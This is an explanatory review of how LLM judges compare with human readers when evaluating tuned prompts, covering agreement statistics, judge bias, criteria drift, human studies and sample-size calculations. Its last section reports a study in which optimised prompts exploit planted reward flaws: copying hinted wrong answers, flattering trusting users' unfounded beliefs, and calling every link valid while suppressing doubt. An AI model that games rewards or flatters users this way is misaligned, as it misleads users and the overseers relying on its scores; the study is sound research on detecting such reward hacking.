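| Choosing the more persuasive argument | GPT-5-mini | 72.0% (with the majority) | 56.0% |
| Scoring research ideas | GPT-6 Astra | Correlation of 0.59 | Correlation of 0.57 |
| Scoring research proposals | Best three judges | Correlation of 0.51 to 0.59 (with the experts' average) | Correlation of 0.56 |
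| Choosing between safety research proposals | Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 77% (estimated) |

In every row but the last, the judge seems to do about as well as another person, or better. This is partly because a judge that sides with the majority will agree with readers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the first summary in every pair. Two readers chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random reader 70% of the time. For the research reports, the figures of 68% for the judge and 58% for the experts are about what one would expect from a judge that usually picks the majority's choice. GPT-5.5 did so on 8 of the 10 pairs, but 10 pairs are too few to be sure of much, and the 95% confidence interval for its 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

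The figures for persuasive arguments need a similar correction. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of about 58 readers 72.0% of the time, while the 56.0% is agreement between two individual readers. It is fairer to compare GPT-5-mini with an individual reader, who agreed with the majority 65.2% of the time. GPT-5-mini's agreement was about 7 percentage points higher, but on 50 pairs that difference could easily be chance.

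Bamberger and colleagues also left out one reader at a time and checked whether the judge matched the remaining readers at least as well as that person did. It did in 84.1% of cases, but a coin toss would do so about 67% of the time, since any choice that matches the left-out reader's counts as a success.

Comparing a judge's scores with the average of two experts' scores can make the judge look better, because the average contains less random error than either expert's own scores and is easier to correlate with. If two experts correlate at 0.56, a third who was just as good would be expected to correlate with their average at about 0.63. The judges in *IdeaScientist* reached 0.51 to 0.59, so they were probably a little worse than a third expert would have been, but still useful for someone who can't afford one. Agreement also varies between judges. In *InsightPro*, the correlation with experts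 was only 0.43 for the small Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra.

People agreed with each other much more often in *TASTE*. The safety researchers first read the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. With so few pairs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, but it was clearly below the 77% estimated for people.

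It's not clear why the safety proposals were so hard. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that both sides had too little to work with, since people spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might help both the models and the researchers. Another possibility is that experienced researchers share standards that, like many of a clinic's, aren't written down anywhere a model could learn them.

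### Close pairs, and a judge that found a clear winner

People agree more often when one output is obviously worse. In each survey, Bamberger and colleagues deliberately spoiled one argument in two of the pairs, and 94% of participants picked the better argument both times. On the ordinary pairs, two participants agreed only 56.0% of the time. When two outputs are similar in quality, personal taste and small lapses of attention decide more of the choices.

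The same study gives less support to the idea that judges also do better on wide gaps. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 70.6% of the closest pairs and 75.0% of the least close, but the researchers had sorted the pairs by how far apart GPT-5-mini itself had ranked them. The least close pairs were no easier for people, who agreed 58.3% of the time on those and 58.4% on the closest.

In the study of psychological depth, researchers used DSPy to build a judge from three open models, adding demonstrations with people's ratings to its prompt. They tested it on an older collection of stories, some by people and some by models of very different ability. The judge passed this test, with scores that correlated at 0.644 with the average human rating, but the researchers then used it to compare outputs that were more alike.

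They then used it on 60 pairs of stories by newer models. Each pair contained one story by a model trained to reason before answering and one by a model without that training. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair without knowing which model had written which story:

| Comparison | Readers preferred the reasoning model | Judge preferred the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (usual effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100.0% |
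| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

Readers' preferences were not clearly different from 50% in any of the three comparisons. The judge favoured one model almost every time in each comparison, and with the DeepSeek models it chose the one that readers liked slightly less. The judge's results alone would have suggested that reasoning models write much better stories.

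The usual agreement figure would not have revealed this. Averaged over everything the raters judged, the judge agreed with people 64.9% of the time, which is higher than the 53.9% agreement between two readers. A judge that makes random mistakes on a third of the pairs will still tend to pick the right model overall, but this one did not, because nearly all its errors favoured the same side. The clinic should therefore compare win rates as well as agreement. If doctors choose the tuned prompt's summaries 55% of the time and the judge chooses them 98% of the time, the judge is biased towards that prompt, whatever the cause.

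Asking more judges would not have helped either, because the researchers' five versions of the judge, which used different models and prompts, all strongly favoured the reasoning models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns that LLM judges can agree with each other while their ratings diverge from people's, so agreement between them is not enough to validate them. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparisons with Gemini 3.5 Flash and got win rates similar to GPT-4o's, which they take as evidence that the gains don't reflect one judge's preferences. The two models may share a bias, though, so the comparison with human readers is better evidence.

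Part of the change may come from the stories. In the older collection, averages over five readers were fairly reliable, with a coefficient of 0.60 on a scale where 1 means no random error. For the newer stories, the coefficient was about 0.27. A tuned prompt and a carefully written zero-shot prompt are likely to produce summaries as close in quality as the newer stories are, and judges tend to be least reliable when quality is that close.

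### Tuning the judge to agree with people

Since an LLM judge is itself a model with a prompt, DSPy can tune it too. The metric is then agreement with human labels. Dropbox did this for search results, and Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms for Aligning Large Language Models*, had tried it earlier with GPT-4o. ("Teleprompter" is an old name for a DSPy optimiser.) Their judge had to decide whether an answer was faithful to a document or contained something the document didn't support. The labels came from HaluBench, a collection of about 15,000 answers. The optimisers had 750 examples for training and 375 for validation, and the accuracy on 375 test examples was:

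| Judge's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot prompt | 80.9% |
| Untuned DSPy program, step by step | 82.1% |
| Tuned with COPRO | 82.1% |
| Tuned with BootstrapFewShot and random search | 84.0% |
| Tuned with MIPROv2 | 85.9% |

The best optimiser, MIPROv2, improved accuracy by 5 points over the plain prompt and by almost 4 over untuned reasoning. The paper also reports micro F1, which should equal accuracy when every example has exactly one label. The two match for the plain prompt, but MIPROv2's micro F1 is only 81.9%, which would reduce its gain over that prompt to one point. The most likely explanation is that the tuned judge sometimes wrote labels with unexpected capitals or punctuation, which DSPy's built-in comparison ignores but a stricter count would mark as wrong. If so, 5 points is the better estimate, although the paper doesn't address the discrepancy.

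The average also combines six sources with very different results. MIPROv2 raised the judge's micro F1 from 82% to 92% on questions about medical research papers, but lowered it from 97% to 90% on questions about COVID and from 91% to 82% on another set. It made no difference on the largest source, which makes up about two thirds of the test set. Several of the others are tiny, and the fall on COVID questions amounts to about two answers. Sarmah and colleagues suspect that the optimisers picked demonstrations mainly from sources where the judge already did well, because that was enough to raise the average. They suggest drawing demonstrations from every source in proportion. The clinic could do the same with short and long letters, or with letters from different departments.

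It is fairly clear-cut whether a document supports an answer. A judge tuned this way could help the clinic catch a summary that changed "stop" to "start", but the study doesn't show that tuning can teach a judge which of two accurate summaries a doctor would rather read.

The short-story judge shows the risk in that harder task. With human ratings among its demonstrations, its scores correlated better with readers' ratings of the older stories than an earlier zero-shot judge's had (0.644 against about 0.51). The researchers note that 0.644 is probably too high, because they used the same stories to choose the judge's settings and to measure its performance. The judge was still biased on newer stories. This matters for prompt tuning because the optimiser changes the outputs that the judge has to score. If the clinic tunes its judge on summaries from the plain prompt, it should collect new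 labels on summaries from the tuned prompt before relying on the judge to compare the two.

### When people change their criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people's standards can change while they are grading, so human labels may not be the fixed target assumed so far. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a prompt's outputs and writes several automatic checks for each criterion. A check can be a few lines of code or an LLM judge. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

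The researchers first compared EvalGen with an automatic tool that chose its own criteria. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic tool's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On notes from doctor-patient conversations, each tool caught only 33% of the bad outputs, so human input at this stage helped in one case and made no difference in the other.

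Nine people who worked with language models then tried EvalGen, most of them on picking out well-known names from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some added or redefined criteria as they went, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant discovered rules while grading that weren't in the prompt, and another thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before starting.

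At the clinic, a doctor might first mark summaries as good if they are accurate and complete. After reading ten that mention relatives' advice, she decides that anything over two sentences is too long, so the summaries she approved that morning would now fail. A judge tuned to her first labels would still follow her old standard, and its disagreement with her new labels would look like the judge's error. She could check for this by regrading some of the early summaries at the end, without seeing her first marks.

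The study was small, with sessions of about an hour, and it doesn't report how many grades changed. Participants disagreed about whether EvalGen's checks matched their grades. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, with an average of 3.8. Still, the study shows that a developer who writes the criteria once, before reading any outputs, may leave out things that matter to users.

*TASTE* has researchers discuss and revise their scores before these become labels. Baig and colleagues attribute some of the high agreement to these discussions. The discussions may have helped people notice things they had missed, though they can also lead people to defer to whoever is most confident. Labels are less trustworthy if people see the judge's reasoning before they grade. In He and colleagues' study of tweets, GPT-4o's explanations seemed to draw people's ratings towards its own, which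 would make the judge appear more accurate than it is.

Some disagreements will remain however carefully people grade. Most of the seven readers in the story study had consistent preferences, but these differed from reader to reader. For six of them, the overall choice closely followed their view of at least one quality, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.83. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 37%. The clinic would need separate judges for the pharmacist who wants every detail and the nurse who wants one line, or it would have to decide whose preference to follow.

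## Experiments in which people compared the outputs

No published study seems to have asked people to choose blind between outputs from a DSPy-tuned prompt and a zero-shot prompt. The closest evidence is limited and comes from other optimisers. In the most relevant experiment, volunteers ranked jokes, poems and stories from four methods, and those from the tuned prompts came last. Other studies found small gains from tuning, or had people judge only part of the comparison.

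### Jokes, poems and stories from four methods

Morain and Ventura (2025), in *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, had language models write jokes, poems, six-word stories and "flash fiction", which here meant stories of under 1,000 characters. They compared four methods:

- **Basic:** a short zero-shot prompt that asked for a joke, say, and added only that it must be new and within a length limit.
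- **Human-engineered:** a zero-shot prompt that the researchers refined by hand. It cast the model as a Pulitzer-winning author and described the themes and the feeling they wanted.
- **OPRO:** a prompt tuned automatically to GPT-4o's scores.
- **R1:** the basic prompt again, but given to DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason before it answers.

GPT-4o wrote the texts for the first three methods. OPRO tunes only the instruction, so its prompts contained no demonstrations either.

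OPRO stands for Optimization by PROmpting. It comes from the 2023 paper *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, in which it beat hand-written prompts on maths and reasoning problems. Morain and Ventura adapted it to creative writing like this:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and a list of up to 20 earlier prompts with their scores, in ascending order.
2. It writes a new prompt of under 500 characters that should score higher.
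3. GPT-4o writes five texts with the new prompt.
4. GPT-4o scores each text from 0 to 100.
5. The average of the five scores becomes the prompt's score. If it beats the lowest score on the list, the new prompt goes on the list.

After 100 rounds for each kind of text, the researchers took the prompt with the highest score.

For step 4, they told GPT-4o to act as a critical judge who is "difficult to please but still fair". It had to rate its agreement with three statements, one each on the text's quality, novelty and creativity. The quality statement for jokes was "This joke is funny." The text's score was the average of the three ratings, or zero if the text was too long or already existed online.

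For the survey, each method wrote 100 texts of each kind, in ten batches of ten. GPT-4o picked the highest-scoring text from each batch, which left 160 texts, ten for each combination of method and kind. The researchers posted the survey on social media and received 189 responses. Each respondent saw 16 of the texts, one from each combination, and first rated them one at a time on the same three statements, from 1 to 5. They then ranked the four jokes in order of preference, then the four poems, and so on. A text earned 4 points for first place and 1 for last.

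| Method | People's average rating | How far GPT-4o overrated the texts | Average ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.28 | 0.19 | 2.74 |
| Human-engineered | 3.33 | 0.53 | 2.52 |
| OPRO | 3.27 | 0.76 | 2.15 |
| R1 | 3.24 | 0.84 | 2.58 |

Adding the first two columns gives GPT-4o's average ratings, about 3.5 for the basic prompt's texts and 4.0 for OPRO's. People's ratings of the two, however, were practically the same.

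OPRO did worse in the rankings. People gave the highest ranking to the method that GPT-4o rated lowest. A text gets one point plus another for each rival it beats, so the basic prompt's score of 2.74 means that its texts beat their rivals 58% of the time, compared with 38% for OPRO's texts.

People rated the texts equally but ranked them very differently. This may be partly because the ratings covered particular qualities, such as whether a story was entertaining or its idea original, while the rankings covered overall preference. Someone who reads two jokes several minutes apart may also give both a 3, but easily say which is better when they appear together.

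### Reasons for caution about OPRO's last place

The results for R1 make the obvious explanation less certain, namely that OPRO raised GPT-4o's scores in ways that made the texts worse for readers. GPT-4o overrated R1's texts even more than OPRO's, although nobody had tuned R1's prompt, and people still ranked R1's texts second. GPT-4o may overrate elaborate writing from any source, and something else may have put readers off OPRO's texts.

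The small error of 0.19 for the basic prompt is also misleading. GPT-4o underrated the novelty of that prompt's jokes, poems and flash fiction by 1.07 points, so it must have overrated other qualities, and the errors partly cancelled out. Novelty and creativity together made up two thirds of the score that OPRO was raising. If readers cared more about whether a joke was funny, the score gave too much weight to novelty and creativity, in addition to relying on GPT-4o's biased ratings.

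The tuned prompt for jokes includes a request for something "so unique and hilarious it transforms the comedy landscape" and a warning that a joke someone has told before "scores zero". The search had copied that warning from the optimiser's own scoring rules. The tuned prompt for six-word stories lists love, loss or transformation as possible themes. It produced "Moonlight kissed gravestone; memories whispered softly", which GPT-4o judged the best of all the six-word stories.

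The tuned prompt for flash fiction goes further and specifies the plot. It tells the model to imagine that rain holds the memories of the people it has fallen on, and to narrate the story as a raindrop. All ten of OPRO's stories in the survey came from this prompt, so readers who disliked them may only have disliked the raindrop narrator. Another run of OPRO could have produced a better or worse idea. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the other three tuned prompts, since each came from a single search. The survey is therefore better evidence about these four prompts than about OPRO in general.

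OPRO's scores were also noisy, because each prompt's score depended on only five texts. The winning prompt had the highest of a hundred or more such scores, so some of its lead was probably luck, as with a small validation set.

GPT-4o's selection further complicates the comparison, because readers saw only the text it chose as the best of each batch of ten, not each method's typical output. This could have helped the basic prompt more than OPRO, since choosing the best of ten gains more when the ten differ more in quality, and the basic prompt's texts were more varied. The average distance in meaning between texts was 0.49 for the basic prompt and 0.38 for OPRO. The difference was largest for jokes (0.75 against 0.52), nearly as large for six-word stories (0.39 against 0.19) and small for flash fiction. But texts that vary in meaning don't necessarily vary in quality, and the selection would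 help only if GPT-4o could identify the better texts, which the other results give reason to doubt.

Low variety probably didn't affect the rankings directly, because each person saw only one OPRO text of each kind. It would matter more to someone who used the prompt every day and might tire of repeated stories told by a raindrop.

The respondents were volunteers with no particular expertise, and were told in the survey to go by first impressions. That seems reasonable for jokes, but readers of poetry might change their minds after a second reading, and a doctor comparing two summaries of the warfarin letter would look for mistakes, which first impressions can miss.

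It is also unclear how many people completed the rankings. The basic prompt's lead over OPRO had a p-value of 0.0037, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand if people had no real preference. If all 189 respondents had completed all four rankings, there would have been 756 rankings, and the gap of 0.59 points would have been about nine times its standard error, with a p-value of almost zero. The reported value is closer to what fewer than a hundred rankings would produce. The rankings came at the end of the survey, so perhaps many people had stopped by then. The leads of R1 and the human-engineered prompt over OPRO had p-values of 0.025 and 0.046. With six pairs of methods to compare, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

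Even with these doubts, the experiment is a real example of a judge scoring a tuned prompt higher when people did not rate its outputs higher and probably ranked them lower. It is weak evidence about how often this would happen with DSPy, which can add demonstrations, and weaker still for tasks where facts matter more than taste.

Morain and Ventura blame the evaluation rather than the search. They expect that OPRO would produce texts people like if people did the scoring. This is plausible, but a hundred rounds with five texts each and three questions per text would take at least 1,500 human answers for jokes alone. They suggest training a model on human judgements of creative writing as a cheaper substitute, but its scores would again only approximate what people like.

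### Summaries closer to a reference

Tuning did slightly better in a test with summaries. In *CriSPO*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an optimiser that adds written criticism to OPRO. A language model compares the program's summaries with human-written ones on aspects it selects, such as length or style, and suggests changes to the prompt. In another call, the model uses these suggestions and the earlier prompts and scores to write the next prompt. GEPA uses written feedback in a similar way.

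The researchers tested CriSPO on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with short summaries. Their hand-written zero-shot prompt was good, with task guidelines and a length limit. On the word-overlap measure ROUGE-1, Claude Instant scored 33.9 with the hand-written prompt, 38.1 with OPRO's prompt and 44.4 with CriSPO's.

Three people with postgraduate degrees then checked summaries of 20 conversations without knowing which prompt had produced them. They split each reference summary into single facts and marked whether each fact appeared in the model's summary. The final figure, between 0 and 1, was the share of facts present, with a penalty for length:

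| Prompt | ROUGE-1 (Claude Instant) | Rating based on people's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 33.9 | 0.58 |
| OPRO | 38.1 | 0.59 |
| CriSPO | 44.4 | 0.63 |

The order is the same in both columns, which supports the metric. But OPRO's gain almost disappeared when people did the checking, and CriSPO's became modest. With 20 conversations, a difference of 0.05 could depend on a few facts.

The checkers agreed closely with each other (kappa = 0.87), far more than readers usually do when choosing between texts, because they had a much easier question to answer. They checked whether each summary mentioned particular facts, and nobody asked them which summary they would rather read. Their marks measure how closely each summary matched the reference, as ROUGE does, but less crudely than ROUGE.

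In one of the conversations, Ralph tells Andrew a joke about sinking a battleship. The reference summary is "Ralph told Andrew a joke." CriSPO's prompt led to a one-sentence summary in which Ralph told a battleship joke and Andrew found it unfunny. OPRO's led to a longer summary that explained the joke and mentioned that Andrew needed a sip of water. CriSPO's is closer to the reference and most people would probably like it best, but a reader who wanted to know the joke would need OPRO's. The clinic would have the same problem if it tuned its prompt to doctors' summaries and readers didn't like the doctors' style.

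### A physician's changes to a tuned prompt

Before 2025, researchers seldom asked people to compare the outputs of optimised prompts, and the models they used are now out of date. The older studies are still useful because they show how automatic scores relate to readers' preferences.

In *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?*, Yao, Jaafar and colleagues (2023) tuned prompts that turn a doctor-patient conversation into a section of a clinical note. Their optimiser had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the correct ones, explain what was wrong with the prompt and rewrite it. A licensed physician and two people without medical training also rewrote the original generic prompt by hand. When GPT-4 wrote the notes, the generic prompt scored 25.0 on ROUGE-1, the physician's version 24.1 and the tuned version 30.0.

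So far the optimiser had clearly beaten the physician. The researchers then had the physician edit the tuned prompts, which lowered the score from 30.0 to 28.8. A separate measure, based on whether the notes contained the right medical terms, hardly changed. On 100 randomly chosen cases, the medical expert preferred the output of the edited prompt 75% of the time and that of the unedited prompt 22%, and had no preference 3% of the time.

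The judge had a stake in this result, which weakens what otherwise looks like a strong case of a higher score with less preferred output. The paper describes its medical expert as one licensed physician, so the same person edited the prompt and then compared outputs from before and after those edits. The physician could probably have recognised them. The tuned prompts made the model write "None" whenever information was missing, and the edits tended to remove this. A different doctor might like an explicit "None", since it shows that the question came up.

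The physician also did not compare the tuned prompt with the generic one. A doctor might have preferred both the edited and the unedited tuned prompts to the zero-shot prompt they started from. Yao and colleagues recommend letting an optimiser tune the prompt first and having an expert adjust it afterwards. The clinic could do this with its checklist prompt by having a doctor read ten summaries and delete whichever instruction kept causing them to mention the patient's sister. The judge's score might well fall slightly, but that alone would not justify undoing the change.

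### When a stronger model makes the prompt matter less

People's judgements agreed with an automatic score in a study of more technical writing. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to describe what individual neurons in an older language model respond to. Despite the title, they rewrote the prompts by hand and used no optimiser. The original prompt listed every word of a text with a number showing how strongly the neuron had reacted. The best of the four new prompts, called Summary, showed the text normally and then listed the words the neuron had reacted to most strongly.

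Five of the researchers rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt lay behind each. The automatic score measured how well another model could predict the neuron's reactions to new text from the description alone:

| Model writing the descriptions | Prompt | People's average rating | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 3.49 | 0.172 |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 4.31 | 0.212 |
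| GPT-4 | Original | 4.37 | 0.175 |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 4.40 | 0.174 |

With GPT-3.5, the new prompt was better on both measures. The two prompts did not differ significantly on either measure with GPT-4, which could apparently understand the awkward original well enough that a clearer layout helped little. The same may be true of today's much stronger models and many reasonable zero-shot prompts, in which case a tuned prompt would be less likely to produce outputs people prefer.

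The score probably helps explain the agreement, because a long or well-phrased description scores no higher unless it also helps predict what the neuron does. A judge that scores summaries by how good they seem has no such test. The clinic could add one by having a second model use only the summary to answer a doctor's usual questions, such as which drug the patient takes and when the procedure is, and then checking the answers against the letter. This test still would not measure how pleasant or quick the summary is to read.

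### A DSPy program graded by GPT-4o

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test of DSPy on text for human readers, but it graded the results only with GPT-4o and a word count. Its aim was to explain the predictions of other machine-learning models in plain language. For instance, a program that predicts house prices can report that a house's living area of 2,090 square feet raised its estimate by 16,382.07. GPT-4o had to turn a list of such figures into a sentence or two.

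They started with a zero-shot prompt of two sentences, which asked for a "human-readable narrative" but set no length or style. They then added examples written by hand, and used BootstrapFewShot to produce more. To qualify, an example had to get full marks for accuracy, completeness and style, and at least 3.5 out of 4 for brevity. GPT-4o graded the first three qualities, and a formula based on the number of words graded brevity:

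| Prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Brevity | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| One hand-written example | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.2 |
| One hand-written and three from DSPy | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

The total rose by 3.7 points, even though accuracy and completeness fell. More than three quarters of the rise came from brevity, which the zero-shot prompt did not mention. Adding a sentence to that prompt to limit the length might have achieved much of this. With a single hand-written example, which needs no optimiser, the total reached 14.2.

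The hand-written example made the explanations shorter and closer to the intended style but less accurate. Adding DSPy's examples recovered some of the lost accuracy, possibly because each of them had already passed the accuracy check. The size of this benefit is unclear. The paper also gives separate results for each of its nine sets of explanations in the two best set-ups, and these average only 3.2 for accuracy and 14.4 in total. Both averages are lower than the figures in the table, which may leave out some of the harder sets.

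The grader agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 explanations for accuracy and 96% of another 50 for completeness. Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on those same explanations until agreement passed 95%, so agreement would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. The grader wrongly marked at least one explanation about mushrooms as inaccurate. It also seems to have penalised phrases like "the larger file size" because it had no information about what size was normal. Grading errors may therefore explain some of the apparent fall in accuracy.

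The human labels covered accuracy and completeness, while the gains came from style and brevity. For style, the researchers checked only that GPT-4o could tell one author's examples from another's. For brevity, they assumed that people prefer shorter explanations when all else is equal. That assumption is reasonable, but the shorter explanations were also less complete. The paper leaves to future work the user studies that could show whether readers would accept that trade-off.

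*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* tested the effect of adding examples to a prompt without an optimiser. Nine physicians scored discharge summaries on a scale from 9 to 45. The median score for summaries by Mixtral 8×7B, an open model, was 28 with zero-shot prompting and 32 when the prompt included four examples. So examples can improve doctors' ratings of a long clinical text, but this result doesn't show that examples chosen by DSPy to raise an LLM judge's scores would do the same.

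### How many comparisons a test needs

The physicians gave each version of the model 270 ratings, but these covered only 30 summaries because all nine physicians scored every one. To plan its own test, the clinic would have to know how many comparisons it needs and how much multiple ratings of the same summary count towards that number.

Suppose each reader picks the better of two summaries, and the tuned prompt's true win rate is *p*. The clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting that *p* differs from 50%, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of independent pairs it needs is approximately

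$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^{2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05, so the clinic needs about 780 pairs. The number falls quickly as the preference gets stronger:

| True win rate of the better prompt | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
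| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

These figures count only pairs in which readers preferred one output. If readers rate 22% of pairs as ties, as they did in the *Persona-Guided* study, the clinic would need about 1,000 pairs to detect a win rate of 55%.

A study with 20 or 30 texts can detect only a very strong preference, which is unlikely between the outputs of a tuned prompt and those of a careful zero-shot prompt.

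It is tempting to make up the numbers by having many people read the same few pairs. This helps less than it seems to, because readers of the same pair tend to notice the same things. If the tuned prompt happened to produce an unusually good summary of the warfarin letter, 20 readers might all choose it, but the clinic would still have learned about only one letter. For *J* pairs with *K* readers each, the judgements are worth about as much as

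$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{JK}{1+(K-1)r}$$

independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between two readers' choices on the same pair. When the two prompts win about equally often, *r* is twice the rate at which readers agree, minus one. Readers who agree 60% of the time, which is typical of close comparisons, have an *r* of 0.2.

With 40 letters and 20 readers, the clinic would collect 800 judgements, which would be enough to detect a win rate of 55% if they were independent. By this formula, they are equivalent to only about 167 independent judgements. Adding readers would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number, 40 letters could never provide the equivalent of more than 200 independent judgements. The clinic would do much better with 780 letters and one reader for each. If it wanted two readers per letter to measure how often they agree, it would need about 470 letters and 940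 judgements.

If one doctor judged all 780 pairs, the clinic would get a precise estimate of only that doctor's preferences, just as the 100 cases in the clinical-note study reflected one physician's. It would be better to divide the pairs among eight doctors, so that each judges just under 100. At a minute per pair, the reading would take about 13 hours in total.

An optimiser may also return a different prompt each time it runs, so even with 780 pairs, the clinic learns only about the prompt it tested. That is enough to decide whether to use that prompt. A researcher who wanted to know whether people generally prefer outputs from prompts tuned by DSPy would have to run the optimiser several times on several tasks and have people read outputs from each resulting prompt.

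## Experiments that optimise against a flawed score

The survey of jokes and poems could not show whether OPRO had exploited an error in GPT-4o's scoring or had just happened on a bad idea, like the story narrated by a raindrop. Comparing finished prompts rarely settles this question, because the prompts differ in too many ways. Researchers can settle it by writing a score with a known flaw, letting an optimiser raise it, and then measuring the outputs with another score that lacks the flaw. If the flawed score rises while the other falls, and the outputs show exactly the behaviour that the flaw rewards, the flaw is very likely the cause.

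Suppose the clinic added 20 points to its judge's score whenever a summary mentioned a relative. After tuning, it could score the summaries again without the bonus. If that score had dropped and the summaries mentioned many relatives, the clinic could attribute the drop to the bonus. This test works only if the score without the bonus plays no part in the tuning. Wahi points out that even an average result can leak information if developers keep using it to choose prompts or decide when to stop.

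### Three tasks with planted flaws

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran this kind of experiment with GEPA. They tuned prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus write the new versions. Like Wahi, they call the flawed score the proxy reward, and they call the other score the true reward. Both run from 0 to 1. They define reward hacking as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

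- **Misleading hints:** The model answers multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user believes it. The proxy reward gives a point for the hinted answer when there is a hint, and for the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always requires the correct answer.
- **Flattery of trusting users:** A simulated user asks about an unfounded belief, for instance that the new streetlights are watching them. Notes on past conversations show whether this user follows AI advice blindly or checks it. For sceptical users, both rewards come from a model that rates the answer on five qualities, including empathy and whether it offers a more realistic explanation. For trusting users, the proxy reward measures only how far the answer agrees with the belief, while the true reward still uses the five qualities.
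- **Word chains:** The model links two words through common phrases, as "rock" leads to "roll" and then to "dice". The user also asks it to list every reason why a link might be invalid. For the proxy reward, a judge reads the whole answer and decides whether the links are valid, so an honest list of weaknesses can cost points. The true reward is the average of two parts: the same judge's score for the chain with all comments removed, and a point for genuine self-criticism.

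The word-chain experiment is closest to the clinic's situation. Its score is flawed because a model's comments on its own work can sway the judge, not because the researchers wrote a rule that rewards bad answers.

GEPA generally raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. These are the results for the prompts with the highest proxy reward in each task:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | How often the model exploited the flaw when it could |
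|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints (six kinds, one prompt each) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 94% to 100% |
| Flattery of trusting users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The table shows how far the two rewards can diverge, but its results are not typical. Across runs, the tuned prompts for word chains had an average true reward of 0.39, and the model exploited the flaw 47% of the time.

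The figures for the hints also follow almost directly from the design of the task. With these prompts, the model still answered about 80% of the questions without hints correctly. If it had ignored the hints and done equally well on the half with hints, its true reward would have been about 0.80 and its proxy reward only a little over 0.40. An optimiser could reach a high proxy reward only by making the model give wrong answers. Few real metrics are this bad, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about ordinary tuning.

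### Exploits in plain English

The problem was visible in the tuned prompts. When the hint was a hidden label naming an answer, the best prompt instructed the model to copy the letter from the label if there was one, and otherwise to solve the question carefully.

The best flattery prompt was about 3,500 characters long and divided users into believers and sceptics according to how they had treated AI advice. The model had to support a believer's idea with talk of quantum physics or cosmic balance, and never doubt it. With sceptics, it had to offer sympathy, state clearly that there was no evidence, and recommend seeing a professional. The best prompt for word chains mixed sound advice, such as looking for a direct link first, with an order to call every link valid and never express doubt.

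Biddulph and Carroll also had a model flag prompts that described the exploit. Depending on the task, 78% to 87% of the flagged prompts led the model to exploit the flaw in at least 40% of cases.

Long prompts can hide such an instruction among others that do nothing. The researchers therefore had a model repeatedly delete parts of a prompt and remeasure the proxy reward. In every task, they could cut prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter prompts still described the exploit. The clinic could do this by hand with its checklist prompt, deleting one line at a time, scoring the result on the validation letters and checking most closely any line whose removal lowers the score.

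### Removing the offending lines

To see whether editing could undo the damage, Biddulph and Carroll gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the flaw and had it delete whatever in the prompt encouraged the model to exploit it. In all three tasks, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model exploited the flaw less often. The paper gives exact averages for the word chains:

| Prompt | True reward | Answers without genuine self-criticism |
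|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the flaw | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited without a description of the flaw | 0.41 | 43% |

The fall in the proxy reward is a good sign here. A lower automatic score is no reason to reverse these changes, just as it was no reason to reverse the physician's edits to the clinical-note prompts.

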